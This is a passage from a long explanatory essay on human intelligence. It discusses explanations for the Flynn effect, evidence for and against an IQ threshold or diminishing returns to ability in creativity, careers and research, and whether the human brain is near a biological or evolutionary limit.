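These figures cover only men, and other studies have found that women with high scores have fewer children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite a study from Iceland in which selection against genes associated with education implied a loss of 0.3 IQ points a decade, a tenth of the usual Flynn effect. Even if the same loss occurred everywhere, it could hide only a small part of a gain or a limit.

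*The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes a Norwegian finding that the decline of large families explains part of the earlier rise in scores. But among men born from 1962 to 1975, scores rose just as fast within families as between them, so smaller families can't have been the main cause of that rise.

### Specialisation

A third possibility is that people have become more specialised. Suppose a generation gains four points on a skill a test leaves out, such as programming, and loses one point on arithmetic, which the test includes. Its test scores fall, although most people would say its abilities have grown overall.

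If people concentrate on different skills, someone who does well on one subtest should be less likely to do well on the others, which would weaken the positive manifold, the tendency of subtest scores to correlate positively. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compared general samples from 2005 and 2024, 1,267 people in all, on six subtests. Scores rose on every subtest, by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations, while the correlations among subtests weakened. Oberleiter and colleagues estimated that the strength of the positive manifold fell by up to 7 percent.

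Andrzejewski and colleagues found a smaller change in Austria on the same test. A single factor accounted for 90.8 percent of the variation in 2005 and 89.2 percent in 2018, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies share the test's original norm group, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The correlations didn't change systematically among the 204 Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers, even though their scores rose. Oberleiter and colleagues suggest that such able people were already specialised. That may be right, but a change would also be hard to detect in a small group that has passed a demanding selection. The selection removes most of the low scorers, which narrows the spread of scores and makes correlations weaker and less certain.

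In a much larger study, *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations*, Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026) analysed 128,610 Europeans aged 50 and over from 22 countries. Between 2005 and 2022, scores rose by 0.48 standard deviations for naming animals in a minute and by 0.38 for recalling a list of ten words straight after hearing it. The correlations among the tests grew slightly stronger, the reverse of what specialisation would produce, though countries differed considerably. Specialisation could still be under way among younger people, whose schooling and jobs have changed more recently, but it does not always accompany rising scores.

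Correlations between subtests can also weaken without anyone specialising. Suppose each subtest score is the sum of a common part with a variance of 60 and a specific part with a variance of 40. The correlation between two subtests is then 60/(60 + 40), or 0.60. If better schooling for the weakest pupils reduces the common variance to 50, the correlation drops to 50/(50 + 40), or 0.56. Low scorers gained most in the 2005–2024 comparison, so this may partly explain the weaker correlations.

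A change in the correlations between subtests doesn't by itself change the average total on a test, which is the sum of the subtest averages whether or not the same people do well on all of them. Specialisation can lower that average only if people get worse at something the test includes. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) interpret the falling scores of German students as tentative evidence that the positive correlations between abilities (the "positive manifold") have weakened, but their test had only one kind of question, so they couldn't check whether different abilities had become less correlated.

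### Have reactions slowed since Victorian times?

In 2013 Michael Woodley, Jan te Nijenhuis and Raegan Murphy argued that general ability had fallen for more than a century while test scores rose. They compared 14 studies, from 1889 to 2004, of simple reaction time, the time a person needs to respond to a signal such as a light. The later studies reported slower reactions. People who react quickly tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, and the researchers used this relation to convert the slowing into a loss of 1.23 IQ points a decade, or 14 points since Victorian times.

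If that were right, the other causes of the Flynn effect must have added more than four points a decade to produce the observed gain of three. Once those causes stopped raising scores, scores would fall, roughly as they have in some countries.

The conversion is weak because a relation between individuals of one generation need not hold between generations, as the Danish data on height and test scores showed. Something that has little to do with reasoning could similarly slow people's reactions.

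It isn't clear that reactions have slowed. The oldest measurements come from Francis Galton, who timed visitors to his London laboratory with a mechanical device, while modern studies use computers. In a reply published the same year, Yulia Dodonova and Yury Dodonov objected that times from such different equipment are not comparable. A screen and a response button can add a few hundredths of a second, which is enough to matter here. David Woods and colleagues tested 1,469 adults in 2015 and measured the delay in their equipment. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds before they subtracted the delay and 213 after.

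Galton had reported times below 190 milliseconds for young people. Woods and colleagues found that reactions slow by about half a millisecond with each year of age, and their participants were as old as 65, so age explains part of the remaining gap. Differences in the samples and procedures could easily explain the rest. Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig cite evidence that processing speed has stayed largely stable in recent decades. Reaction times are therefore poor evidence of a long decline in ability, though the old measurements are too few and uncertain to exclude a small one.

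### Memory span

Short-term memory is a better candidate for a limit hidden by rising scores on other tests. In the usual test, an examiner reads out digits at about one a second, and the test-taker repeats them in the same order (forward span) or in reverse (backward span). Gignac's 2015 analysis of scores from about 7,000 adults found that forward span averaged 6.56 digits and backward span 4.88, and that neither rose between 1923 and 2008. In their study of older Europeans, Andrzejewski and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence of stagnation. Fluid reasoning scores rose greatly over the period Gignac studied, even though people with a long memory span tend to reason well.

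A test ceiling is an unlikely explanation, since the Wechsler tests go up to nine digits forward. But a larger analysis found small trends. Wongupparaj, Wongupparaj and colleagues (2017), in *The Flynn effect for verbal and visuospatial short-term and working memory*, collected 1,754 samples spanning 43 years, with almost 140,000 people. The year of publication had a correlation of 0.12 with average forward digit span and −0.06 with average backward span. Squared, these correlations mean that the year accounts for about 1.4 percent of the variation between samples in forward span and 0.4 percent in backward span.

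Wongupparaj and colleagues take the opposite trends as support for the theory that specialised abilities have improved while *g* has declined. Backward span requires people to rearrange the digits as well as hold them, so it plausibly depends more on general ability. But trends this weak could come from small changes in who took part or in how examiners gave the test. In both analyses, memory for digits has changed very little compared with scores on matrices.

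There may be a real limit here, but training can raise digit span far above seven. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described in 1980 how a student with an average memory raised his span from 7 digits to 79 by practising for more than 230 hours over a year and a half. He was a keen runner and learned to remember groups of three or four digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he combined these groups into larger ones.

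When the researchers switched from digits to letters, his span dropped back to about six. Hundreds of hours of practice had apparently not enlarged his short-term memory. He could still hold only a few separate items at once, but each item now stood for several digits. His knowledge of running let him store these items in long-term memory and retrieve them.

Even an untrained person's digit span may depend partly on such knowledge. Jones and Macken (2015), in *Questioning short-term memory and its measurement*, argue that digit span measures long-term associative learning. In their view, people remember digits better than other material because they often encounter random strings of digits, for example in telephone numbers. If so, a flat digit span could mean that people's experience with digits stayed about the same, and it might be hard to tell an increase in memory capacity from a change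 in that experience.

Still, 85 years of flat scores are better evidence of a limit than a curve that levels off after a long rise. Schooling, nutrition and health improved enormously in that time, but the average digit span hardly changed, so these improvements can apparently do little to raise it. That doesn't establish a limit for human brains in general, because some people have a much longer span than average without training, and nobody has ruled out that a drug or other treatment could raise the average.

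People also got better at reasoning tests even though their span stayed fixed. They can learn to treat a complicated pattern as one familiar thing, as the student did with running times, or write down what they can't remember. Someone who can hold only seven digits in mind can multiply two ten-digit numbers with a pencil and paper.

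## Does each further step in ability bring people less?

Average scores have risen by about 30 IQ points in a century, but someone in the top 1 in 10,000 scores about 56 points above the average. Comparing individuals therefore shows how useful ability is at levels that no country's average has come near. If ability stopped being useful at some level, people far above that level would achieve no more than people who had just reached it.

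If each further step in ability brought people less, that would be a case of diminishing returns, in which equal additions to an input bring smaller and smaller additions to an output. Ability could still go higher. The input here is a score on a mental test, and the output can be anything from a count of patents to a salary. Returns may shrink for one output and not for another.

### A threshold at 120?

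Many people believe that intelligence matters up to an IQ of about 120, which roughly 9 percent of people exceed, and that above that, other qualities decide who succeeds. Psychologists call this the threshold hypothesis. The physician Nancy Andreasen, quoted in Clear's *Threshold Theory*, wrote that most creative people are "pretty smart, but they don't have to be that smart". Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) name Howard Gardner, Donald MacKinnon and Joseph Renzulli among researchers who suggested a threshold.

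Much of the belief in diminishing returns goes back to a study by Lewis Terman, who in 1921 began to follow about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs of around 140 or higher. Many had successful careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's staff had tested as boys and turned down, both later won the physics prize. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at most a few Americans in a million win a Nobel Prize in science. A group of 1,500 would probably have had no winner even if each member had a hundred times the usual chance.

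A better argument for a threshold is that some fields require a minimum level of ability. Someone who can't follow the mathematics of physics can't be a physicist. Among those who can, persistence, curiosity and the choice of a good problem may matter more than being even quicker at mathematics. If so, ability should make a large difference up to the minimum and little difference above it.

The psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed something close to this in the 1960s. He thought a high IQ was almost necessary, but not sufficient, for high scores on tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different ideas. The points on a graph of creativity against IQ would then form a triangle, with low creativity scores at every IQ and high ones only at high IQs. Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, found this pattern in eight studies with 12,255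 people.

A triangular pattern doesn't imply a threshold, though. Suppose the highest possible creativity score rises in a straight line with IQ, and people at each IQ are spread evenly between zero and that maximum. The average is then half the maximum, so it also rises in a straight line and never levels off. Later researchers turned Guilford's idea into a threshold, but he had looked for a break in his own data and found none, according to *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020).

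### Tests of creativity

The traditional way to look for a threshold is to split people at an IQ of 120 and compare the correlation between IQ and creativity in the two groups. This method tends to show a threshold even where there isn't one. Suppose IQ and creativity have a linear relation and correlate at 0.30 in the whole population. The correlation would then be 0.26 among people below 120 and only 0.13 among those above. It is weaker in the higher group because that group covers a narrower range of IQs, even though each IQ point adds the same amount of creativity throughout the range.

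In 2013, Emanuel Jauk and colleagues tried a better method, segmented regression, which fits two straight lines and estimates from the data the IQ at which they meet. They asked 297 adults to think of unusual uses for a can, a knife and a hairdryer, among other tasks. The lines met at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, about 100 for having two original ideas, and about 120 for having many original ideas.

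These results are probably the best evidence for the threshold hypothesis, because the threshold was higher for harder tasks, as one would expect if each task required a certain level of ability. But when Jauk and colleagues asked people what they had done in creative fields from cooking to science, they found no threshold, and higher intelligence went with more creative achievement even at fairly high levels. This counts against the threshold hypothesis, which is mainly a claim about achievement.

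Even the bends that Jauk and colleagues found may come partly from people who weren't trying. In *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019) noticed a few participants with measured IQs of around 60, which is surprising in a sample recruited through a newspaper and a university mailing list. Some people may have taken part for the money and made little effort. Someone with a true score of 120 on both tests who performs at half their ability gets 60 on both, which makes the two scores look related at the low end.

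Sorjonen and colleagues simulated 400 people whose true IQ and true creativity were unrelated, then lowered both scores by a random proportion that was small for most people and large for a few. Low motivation, illness or trouble understanding the instructions could have this effect on real scores. The lowered IQ and creativity scores correlated at 0.31. Segmented regression found a break at an IQ of exactly 120, with a correlation of 0.32 below it and close to zero above it. The simulation shows that a convincing threshold can appear when ability and creativity are unrelated, but not that this happened in any particular study.

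Weiss and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 456 Austrian teenagers and young adults and on 438 adults aged 18 to 49. Intelligence correlated with divergent thinking at 0.19 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. Using segmented regression, they found no significant break in either group. They list nine earlier studies, of which five reported a threshold and four did not. The two studies that deliberately included many gifted people were among the four that did not. Weiss and colleagues recommend abandoning the hypothesis.

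The researchers' data include too few high scorers to support such a strong conclusion. Only 47 people in the first group and 43 in the second scored above 120. With so few people, the random error in a correlation is about 0.15, so they could not have distinguished a modest benefit of further ability from no benefit.

A much larger study has since found some flattening, but at a different IQ level. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026) covered 9,358 Hong Kong students aged 6 to 20 who attended an enrichment programme and had an average IQ of almost 120. The students listed uses for everyday things such as a newspaper. The best single break in how the number of ideas rose with IQ came at 102, and there was no break at 120. Below 102, ten extra IQ points went with one more idea, and above it with about 0.3 more.

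Returns may diminish for the number of ideas a student can list, with most of the change near the average IQ. The evidence for a break in the slope is slight, because the bent line fitted only marginally better than a straight one by the researchers' criterion. A few unmotivated students could also have steepened the lower part of the line. The number of uses someone can think of for a newspaper is also a poor measure of creative work.

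*A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* proposes that the benefit of intelligence varies with personality traits such as openness to new experience, so any threshold would depend on them too. This is plausible, since a clever person with no interest in new ideas may never use their intelligence creatively. Weiss and colleagues object that the proposal gives researchers one more way to search their data until they find a threshold.

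### Study, work and health

If a certain level of ability is good enough, employers and universities could choose among everyone above it by other qualities. Arneson, Sackett and Beatty tested in 2011 whether such a level exists, using four large data sets from education and employment. Performance kept rising with test scores at the upper end, which supports the view that more ability is better.

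*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) covers many more outcomes. It compares ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life in four representative samples from the United States and Britain, totaling 48,558 people. Most outcomes improved with ability in a roughly straight line or hardly depended on it. Fitting curves instead of straight lines explained, on average, only 0.1 percent more of the differences between people, and most of the larger curves did not reappear in other samples. The researchers found no level at which higher ability became harmful. In a smaller study, Clearer Thinking, a website that offers psychological tests, found mostly negligible differences between people of low, average and high IQ in how closely IQ was related to outcomes.

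This is strong evidence against a low threshold, but the 0.1 percent figure is weaker evidence about very able people than it seems. Suppose an outcome rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability and then stops rising at some IQ. A rough calculation shows how much better a bent line would fit than a straight one.

| IQ at which the benefit stops | Extra variation a bent line explains |
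|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 120 | 0.2% |
| 130 | 0.05% |

If a higher IQ brought no further benefit past 130, the statistics for the whole sample would barely change, because only about 2 percent of people score higher. In a sample of this size, this is still about 1,100 people, enough for a direct comparison, but few of them would score above 145. To study that range, researchers have to select very able people from the start.

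### Inside the top 1 percent

Since the 1970s, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has identified children in the United States who score in the top 1 percent on the SAT, the college entrance test, at about age 13, and has followed them for decades. The test is hard enough at that age to separate the very able from the exceptional. If the same children had waited until 17 to take it, nearly all would have scored close to the maximum.

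*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson and colleagues, 2010) reports that differences in ability within the top 1 percent predicted education, careers and creative work decades later. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes the comparison for more than 2,300 of these children, divided into quarters by their scores at 13. If the scores were normally distributed, the average IQ was about 136 in the lowest quarter and 147 in the highest, so everyone was well above the supposed threshold.

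More than 25 years later, the researchers counted how many had earned a doctorate, published a scientific or literary work, obtained a patent or reached the top 5 percent of incomes. People in the highest quarter were much more likely to have done these things than people in the lowest quarter, and even the lowest quarter did far better than the general public. Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier studies missed such differences because their tests were too easy, their samples too small, their outcomes too common or their follow-up too short. For example, almost every able student can finish a first degree, so a study that counts first degrees will find a plateau.

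The highest scorers may have done better only because they got into better universities. But *Intellectual Precocity* reports similar results after allowing for education level and university standing. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* examined 1,586 people from the top 1 percent and compared those with the same final degree. Among people with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the mathematics score at 13. The degree is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, though a high score at that age may also reflect ambitious parents or an unusually good school.

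Two groups of even more able children had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning. One group of 320 came from the same study, and the other, of 259, came from a talent search at Duke University. In the first group, 44 percent earned a doctorate and 15 percent a patent, compared with 37 and 9 percent in the Duke group. In the general population, fewer than 2 percent have a doctorate and about 1 percent have a patent.

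Lubinski and Benbow conclude that these people achieved more than the rest of the top 1 percent. The gap is clearer on some measures than on others. In the first group, 7.5 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university, and in the Duke group 4.3 percent did. Among 1,650 people in the top 1 percent in mathematics, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, which is close to the Duke figure. But researchers had followed those people for about four decades and the more able groups for about three, so the more able groups had had less time to earn tenure.

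High test scores are not the only route to such careers. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13 with 586 students from leading American graduate programmes in science and mathematics. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful. The graduate students had already shown years of interest and hard work, which apparently made up for any difference in test scores. This fits the view that other qualities matter greatly at the top, but further ability might still have helped the graduate students.

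The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test than the SAT. Each country sends up to six school students, who attempt six problems worth 42 points in total. Agarwal and Gaule reported in 2020 that each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications later in life and 4.5 percent more citations. Ten extra points would correspond to about 29 percent more publications and 55 percent more citations. Nearly all contestants are far above the level where a threshold might lie, yet their scores still predicted how much research they would produce.

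Opportunity also affected how much contestants published. Those from poor countries published about a third less than those from rich countries with the same score. Someone who scores high in a country without well-funded universities may never become a mathematician. This weakens the relation between scores and research output, but it doesn't make ability less useful for research.

Evidence on inventors supports the same conclusion. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) describes a study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who combined patent records with the test scores of Finnish conscripts. Fewer than 1 percent of men who scored below the median on a test like Raven's matrices became inventors, compared with about 7 percent of those with the highest score. The share kept rising up to the highest score. Patents are a rough measure of achievement, since many are worth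 little, but by this measure the returns to ability increase rather than diminish.

### Top earners and managers

The best-known evidence that returns to ability flatten comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the pay of some 59,000 men with their scores on the military's ability test. Higher-paid men generally scored higher, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. For example, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability (Linköping University, 2023).

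According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), the researchers think luck and family background probably play a major role among top earners. Someone whose parents own a company, or who joins a firm just before it expands, can earn far more than an equally able person.

Terviö repeated the analysis on Finnish men, who took a similar test, and found no plateau. The average test score was in the 60th percentile for men in the 80th percentile of earnings, the 68th for men in the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1 percent of earners. Average scores rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same.

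Terviö calls the difference a mystery. Swedish business owners may take more of their income in forms that don't count as earnings, or the Swedes who later became rich may have tried less hard on the test. Neither explanation has direct support. His note is preliminary. The Finnish wage records also replace the highest wages with a typical figure for the top 1 percent, but that should have made a plateau more likely to appear, so it doesn't explain why he found none.

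Very high intelligence may also cause problems for leaders. Antonakis, House and Simonton studied 379 middle managers in 2017 and asked their colleagues to rate their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. They tested the explanation that colleagues find it hard to follow a leader whose reasoning is much more complex than their own.

If that is right, the best IQ for a manager depends on the team. A manager with an IQ of 140 may be too far ahead of colleagues who average 105 but well matched to those who average 125. The ratings also measure how well managers seemed to lead, not the results they achieved. The falling part of the curve depends on the managers who scored above 130, and there were probably no more than a few dozen of them, since the managers' average IQ was about 111.

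### How luck, hiring and units bend the curve

The Swedish study measures how able high earners are. Measuring how much able people earn can give a very different answer. In an imaginary country, every 15 IQ points raise pay by 20 percent at all levels of ability, and luck triples the pay of one person in a hundred, regardless of ability.

The top 1 percent of earners in this country are almost all lucky people of ordinary ability, with an average IQ of about 101. The next 1 percent are almost all very able people without special luck, with an average IQ of about 139. Average ability would therefore drop steeply at the top of the earnings scale, even though another 15 points of IQ raise everyone's earnings by the same 20 percent. Real luck is less extreme, but a weaker version of this effect could produce the Swedish plateau. Terviö also calculated the later earnings of Finnish men with different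 test scores, and found that earnings rose with ability over the whole range, somewhat faster at the top.

Hiring can hide the value of ability in another way. Suppose ability and drive are each scored in whole points from 0 to 10, all combinations are equally common, and performance is their sum. A firm hires only people whose total is at least 14. Employees with an ability of 6 must have a drive of 8, 9 or 10, so their average performance is 15. Employees with an ability of 9 can have a drive of 5 to 10, so their average performance is 16.5. Three more points of ability go with only 1.5 more points of performance inside the firm, because its less able employees have more drive on average.

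Demanding professions select more strictly, so this effect can make ability look less useful at higher levels. It may explain why doctors and judges who differ in ability don't differ in prestige. Universities select doctoral students for ability and determination, which should weaken the relation between ability and achievement among people with doctorates. Early scores still predicted their patents and papers, which makes the results within the top 1 percent more convincing.

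The units of the outcome matter as well. Suppose each step in ability raises pay by 10 percent, starting from €40,000.

| Steps in ability | Pay | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €40,000 | |
| 1 | €44,000 | €4,000 |
| 2 | €48,400 | €4,400 |
| 3 | €53,240 | €4,840 |
| 4 | €58,564 | €5,324 |

Each further step in ability adds more euros to income than the one before, but the same percentage, so the line is straight on a logarithmic scale. Returns may diminish if the outcome is how much people enjoy their income, since an extra €5,000 usually matters less to someone who already earns more. The shape of the olympiad results also depends on the scale. A constant gain of 2.6 percent per point gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but a steepening curve when plotted as the number of papers.

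In Terviö's data, the shape of the relation between test scores and earnings depends on the scales used. When he ranked both in percentiles, the relation was almost straight between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability and slightly steeper above. The steepening at the top was more visible with earnings in euros. Percentiles of ability can also exaggerate the steepening, because they are not equal steps in the underlying score. In a normal distribution, the distance from the 98th to the 99th percentile is about eleven times the distance from the 50th to the 51st. But Terviö also found the steepening with standardised scores, so percentiles can't be the whole explanation.

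Competition can also make pay rise faster than the quality of work. If two lawyers compete for a case worth €1 million, the better one may get the whole fee, even if her arguments are only slightly better than her rival's.

### Spearman's law is about something else

Psychologists also use the phrase "law of diminishing returns" for a finding about the tests themselves. In 1927 Charles Spearman, who had introduced the idea of a general factor, reported that scores on different mental tests were more closely related among less able children. The average correlation was 0.78 in a small group of children with intellectual disabilities and 0.47 among other children.

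Spearman's law concerns how well a person's score on one test predicts their score on another, not how much people gain from being more able. The correlation between vocabulary and mental rotation could be weaker among more able people even if each extra point on either test helped people at work as much as the one before. Weiss and colleagues note that some researchers have used the law to explain a creativity threshold, but find that it gives no reason to expect one at any particular level.

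The evidence for the law is mixed, according to the same paper. Sorjonen and colleagues suggest that unmotivated test-takers could produce part of the effect, just as they can produce a false threshold. Someone who is ill or bored does badly on every test, which raises the correlations among low scorers.

If the law holds, a single total score describes very able people less well, and this affects how researchers should study them. Lubinski and Benbow report that some children in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics had verbal scores only around the cutoff for the top 1 percent. In a group of 563 gifted children, the pattern of mathematical, verbal and spatial scores helped predict what kind of creative work they would produce by age 48. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 percent of the differences among those who had published or patented something, and spatial scores for another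 7.5 percent. A study that uses only a total score may therefore find small returns at the top because it doesn't measure the separate abilities that matter in each field.

### How far up the evidence goes

Returns to ability flatten most clearly for outcomes that don't measure difficult work, such as how many ideas people list in a few minutes or what their colleagues think of them. Returns show little sign of flattening for research and invention. The ranges below are approximate because the studies used different tests.

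| Outcome | Do returns flatten? | IQ up to which the data say much |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas on a test | Perhaps, above about 100 | 145 |
| Education, work and health | Little sign of it | 130 |
| Pay | Disputed: average ability levels off among top earners in Sweden but not in Finland | 126 in Sweden, 135 in Finland |
| Ratings of managers | Yes, and they fall above about 120 | 130 |
| Patents and scientific papers | No | 145, with a few hundred people above 155 |
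| Mathematical research | No | Olympiad contestants, for whom no reliable IQ scores exist |

The Swedish figure is low because the military sorted men into nine bands, and the top band began at about 126. The Swedish data can't show differences among the roughly 4 percent of people who score above that. The olympiad data probably extend to the highest levels, but they cover only one kind of ability and one kind of work.

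All these studies measure what one person gains from being abler than other people. If everyone became 10 points abler, universities would not have more tenured posts to give, and the top 1 percent of earners would not include a larger share of people. Some benefits of individual ability would therefore disappear if the whole population shared it. Other benefits don't show up in anyone's career, such as the help a better vaccine gives to millions of people besides its inventor. So the returns to a society from higher ability could be larger or smaller than the returns to the people who have it.

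## Is the human brain near a biological limit?

Greater cognitive ability seems to help people make discoveries and inventions even at the highest levels researchers have studied. If it also helped our ancestors, natural selection should have favoured it for a few million years. Diminishing returns may explain why evolution did not make people even more able, if the drawbacks of each further improvement in the brain eventually matched its benefits.

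### What a better brain would cost

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy (Bostrom and Sandberg, *The Wisdom of Nature*, 2008). In newborns, it uses about 60 percent. For people who often went hungry, a larger brain left less energy for the rest of the body. A baby's head must also fit through its mother's pelvis, and a wider pelvis makes walking on two legs less efficient.

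Wiring is a less obvious constraint. Suppose every processing unit in a brain has its own fibre to every other unit. Ten units need 10 × 9 = 90 fibres, 20 need 380 and 40 need 1,560, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the wiring. Real brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only some of the others. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each module of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects directly to about a thousand others. A signal can then get from one module to another in about two steps.

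Wiring takes up a greater share of the volume in larger brains. Its share is 9 percent in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35 percent in humans. If the trend continued, wiring would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the size of ours. Longer fibres also delay signals. Thicker fibres carry them faster but take up more room, which pushes everything else further apart. *Why is brain size so important* (2000) explains that larger brains ease these problems by becoming more modular, which shortens many connections.

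Hofman extended the trends to brains larger than any primate's and concluded that processing capacity would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times today's size. He estimates that modern humans have about two thirds of that maximum capacity. In 1995, Peter Cochrane and colleagues estimated that the human brain was 20 to 30 percent below its optimum, which they placed at about twice the present volume. By these estimates, a brain of our kind could have at most 25 to 50 percent more processing capacity than ours.

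Hofman's estimate is less reliable than it looks. The two-thirds figure is based on the volume of the structures beneath the cortex. In his model, these structures grow until the whole brain reaches about 3,500 cubic centimetres, then shrink as cortex and wiring crowd them out. He gives no evidence that their volume tracks reasoning ability. His primate data also stop at the human brain, which is about 1,400 cubic centimetres, so the predicted peak lies far beyond them.

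Hofman thinks wiring would limit the brain before energy, heat or childbirth did. Blood flow could increase to feed and cool a larger brain, and he cites calculations that neither energy nor heat alone would stop growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* similarly argues that even if surgeons could get around the birth canal's limit on head size, adding neurons or speeding up their signals would soon meet physical limits.

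Improving one mental faculty can also make another worse, or go past the point where more of it helps. Persistence, for example, can be too low or too high. Suppose a forager picks berries from bushes five minutes' walk apart, and gets a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of a bush's berries in *t* minutes. The forager gathers 4.5 bushes' worth an hour by leaving each bush after one minute, 6.3 by leaving after three, and 4.0 by leaving after ten. Concentration probably works similarly, since someone who never gives up on a failing approach won't find a better one.

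This may be why drugs that sharpen concentration don't help everyone. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people alert, improved performance only among those with lower IQs. In 2009 Martha Farah and colleagues found that amphetamine helped weak performers on a word-association task and made strong performers worse. Too good a memory can also be a handicap. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man with an apparently limitless memory who struggled to recognise faces because every change of expression looked new to him.

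People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. If such conflicts were the main reason people differ, those people would tend to do badly on the others. The conflicts could still exist, just as people with more money tend to spend more on both housing and holidays even though they can't spend the same euro twice. But people evidently differ in something that helps most faculties at once, so a brain can be better all round.

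### Plateaus in the fossil record

Over the past three million years, the brains of our ancestors and their relatives grew from about 450 cubic centimetres, close to the size of a great ape's, to between 1,350 and 1,500, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen studies of fossil skulls and found four phases rather than steady growth.

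| Years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Little change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growing |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Little change |
| 0.7 million to 10,000 | Growing |

Human brain size has been on a plateau for about 10,000 years, which is far too short to be much evidence of a biological limit. An earlier plateau lasted about 800,000 years, from roughly 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago, before growth resumed.

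In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) stress that brain size increased irregularly, and report that the increase happened independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*. Larger brains apparently gave a net advantage in several places, but not everywhere. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall and lived on an Indonesian island until roughly 50,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres and still made sophisticated tools.

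Human brains may even have shrunk recently. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the fall at about 10 percent, or 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, over the past 10,000 years. But Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed skull measurements in 2022 and found no such decline. A mathematical model of brain growth in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* produces a fall of only about 20 grams, beginning some 180,000 years ago. If the larger, later fall is real, it is another reason not to treat brain size as a measure of what people can do, because people invented farming, writing and science over the same period.

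### Why selection can stop early

Natural selection depends on how many offspring survive. It stops enlarging the brain when the drawbacks of more tissue reduce that number as much as the benefits raise it, even if the extra tissue would make people more intelligent. In the imaginary species below, every addition to the brain raises ability by the same amount.

| Addition to the brain | Gain in ability | Extra surviving children from greater ability | Children lost when food is scarce | Children lost when food is plentiful |
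|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 cm³ | 5 points | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Second 100 cm³ | 5 points | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Third 100 cm³ | 5 points | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Fourth 100 cm³ | 5 points | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

While food is scarce, selection stops after the second addition of brain tissue, because the third would reduce the number of surviving children. Returns to brain tissue diminish when measured in surviving children, but not when measured in ability. If food becomes plentiful, each of the four additions increases the number of surviving children.

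Bostrom and Sandberg's "evolutionary optimality challenge" applies this reasoning to proposed human enhancements. Anyone who proposes one has to explain why people did not already evolve to have it. One acceptable answer is that the trade-offs have changed. Food is now abundant in rich countries, and caesarean sections allow babies with large heads to survive birth. Another is that people value things that don't increase the number of their descendants. Contraception, for example, is useful to people, but selection would never have produced it.

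The remaining explanation is that evolution could not produce a smarter brain. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of silicon chips, which might have helped an animal think but which no animal could grow. Selection also can't reach a better design if every small step toward it lowers fitness. Selection is slow, too. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. Writing and algebra are only a few thousand years old, so selection has had little time to adapt the brain to them.

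A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would pass this test, because needing extra food and a slower childhood is much less dangerous now than it was for hunter-gatherers. A drug that let people sleep less is more doubtful, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions. Passing the test only removes a reason for suspicion, and researchers would still have to show that the treatment works.

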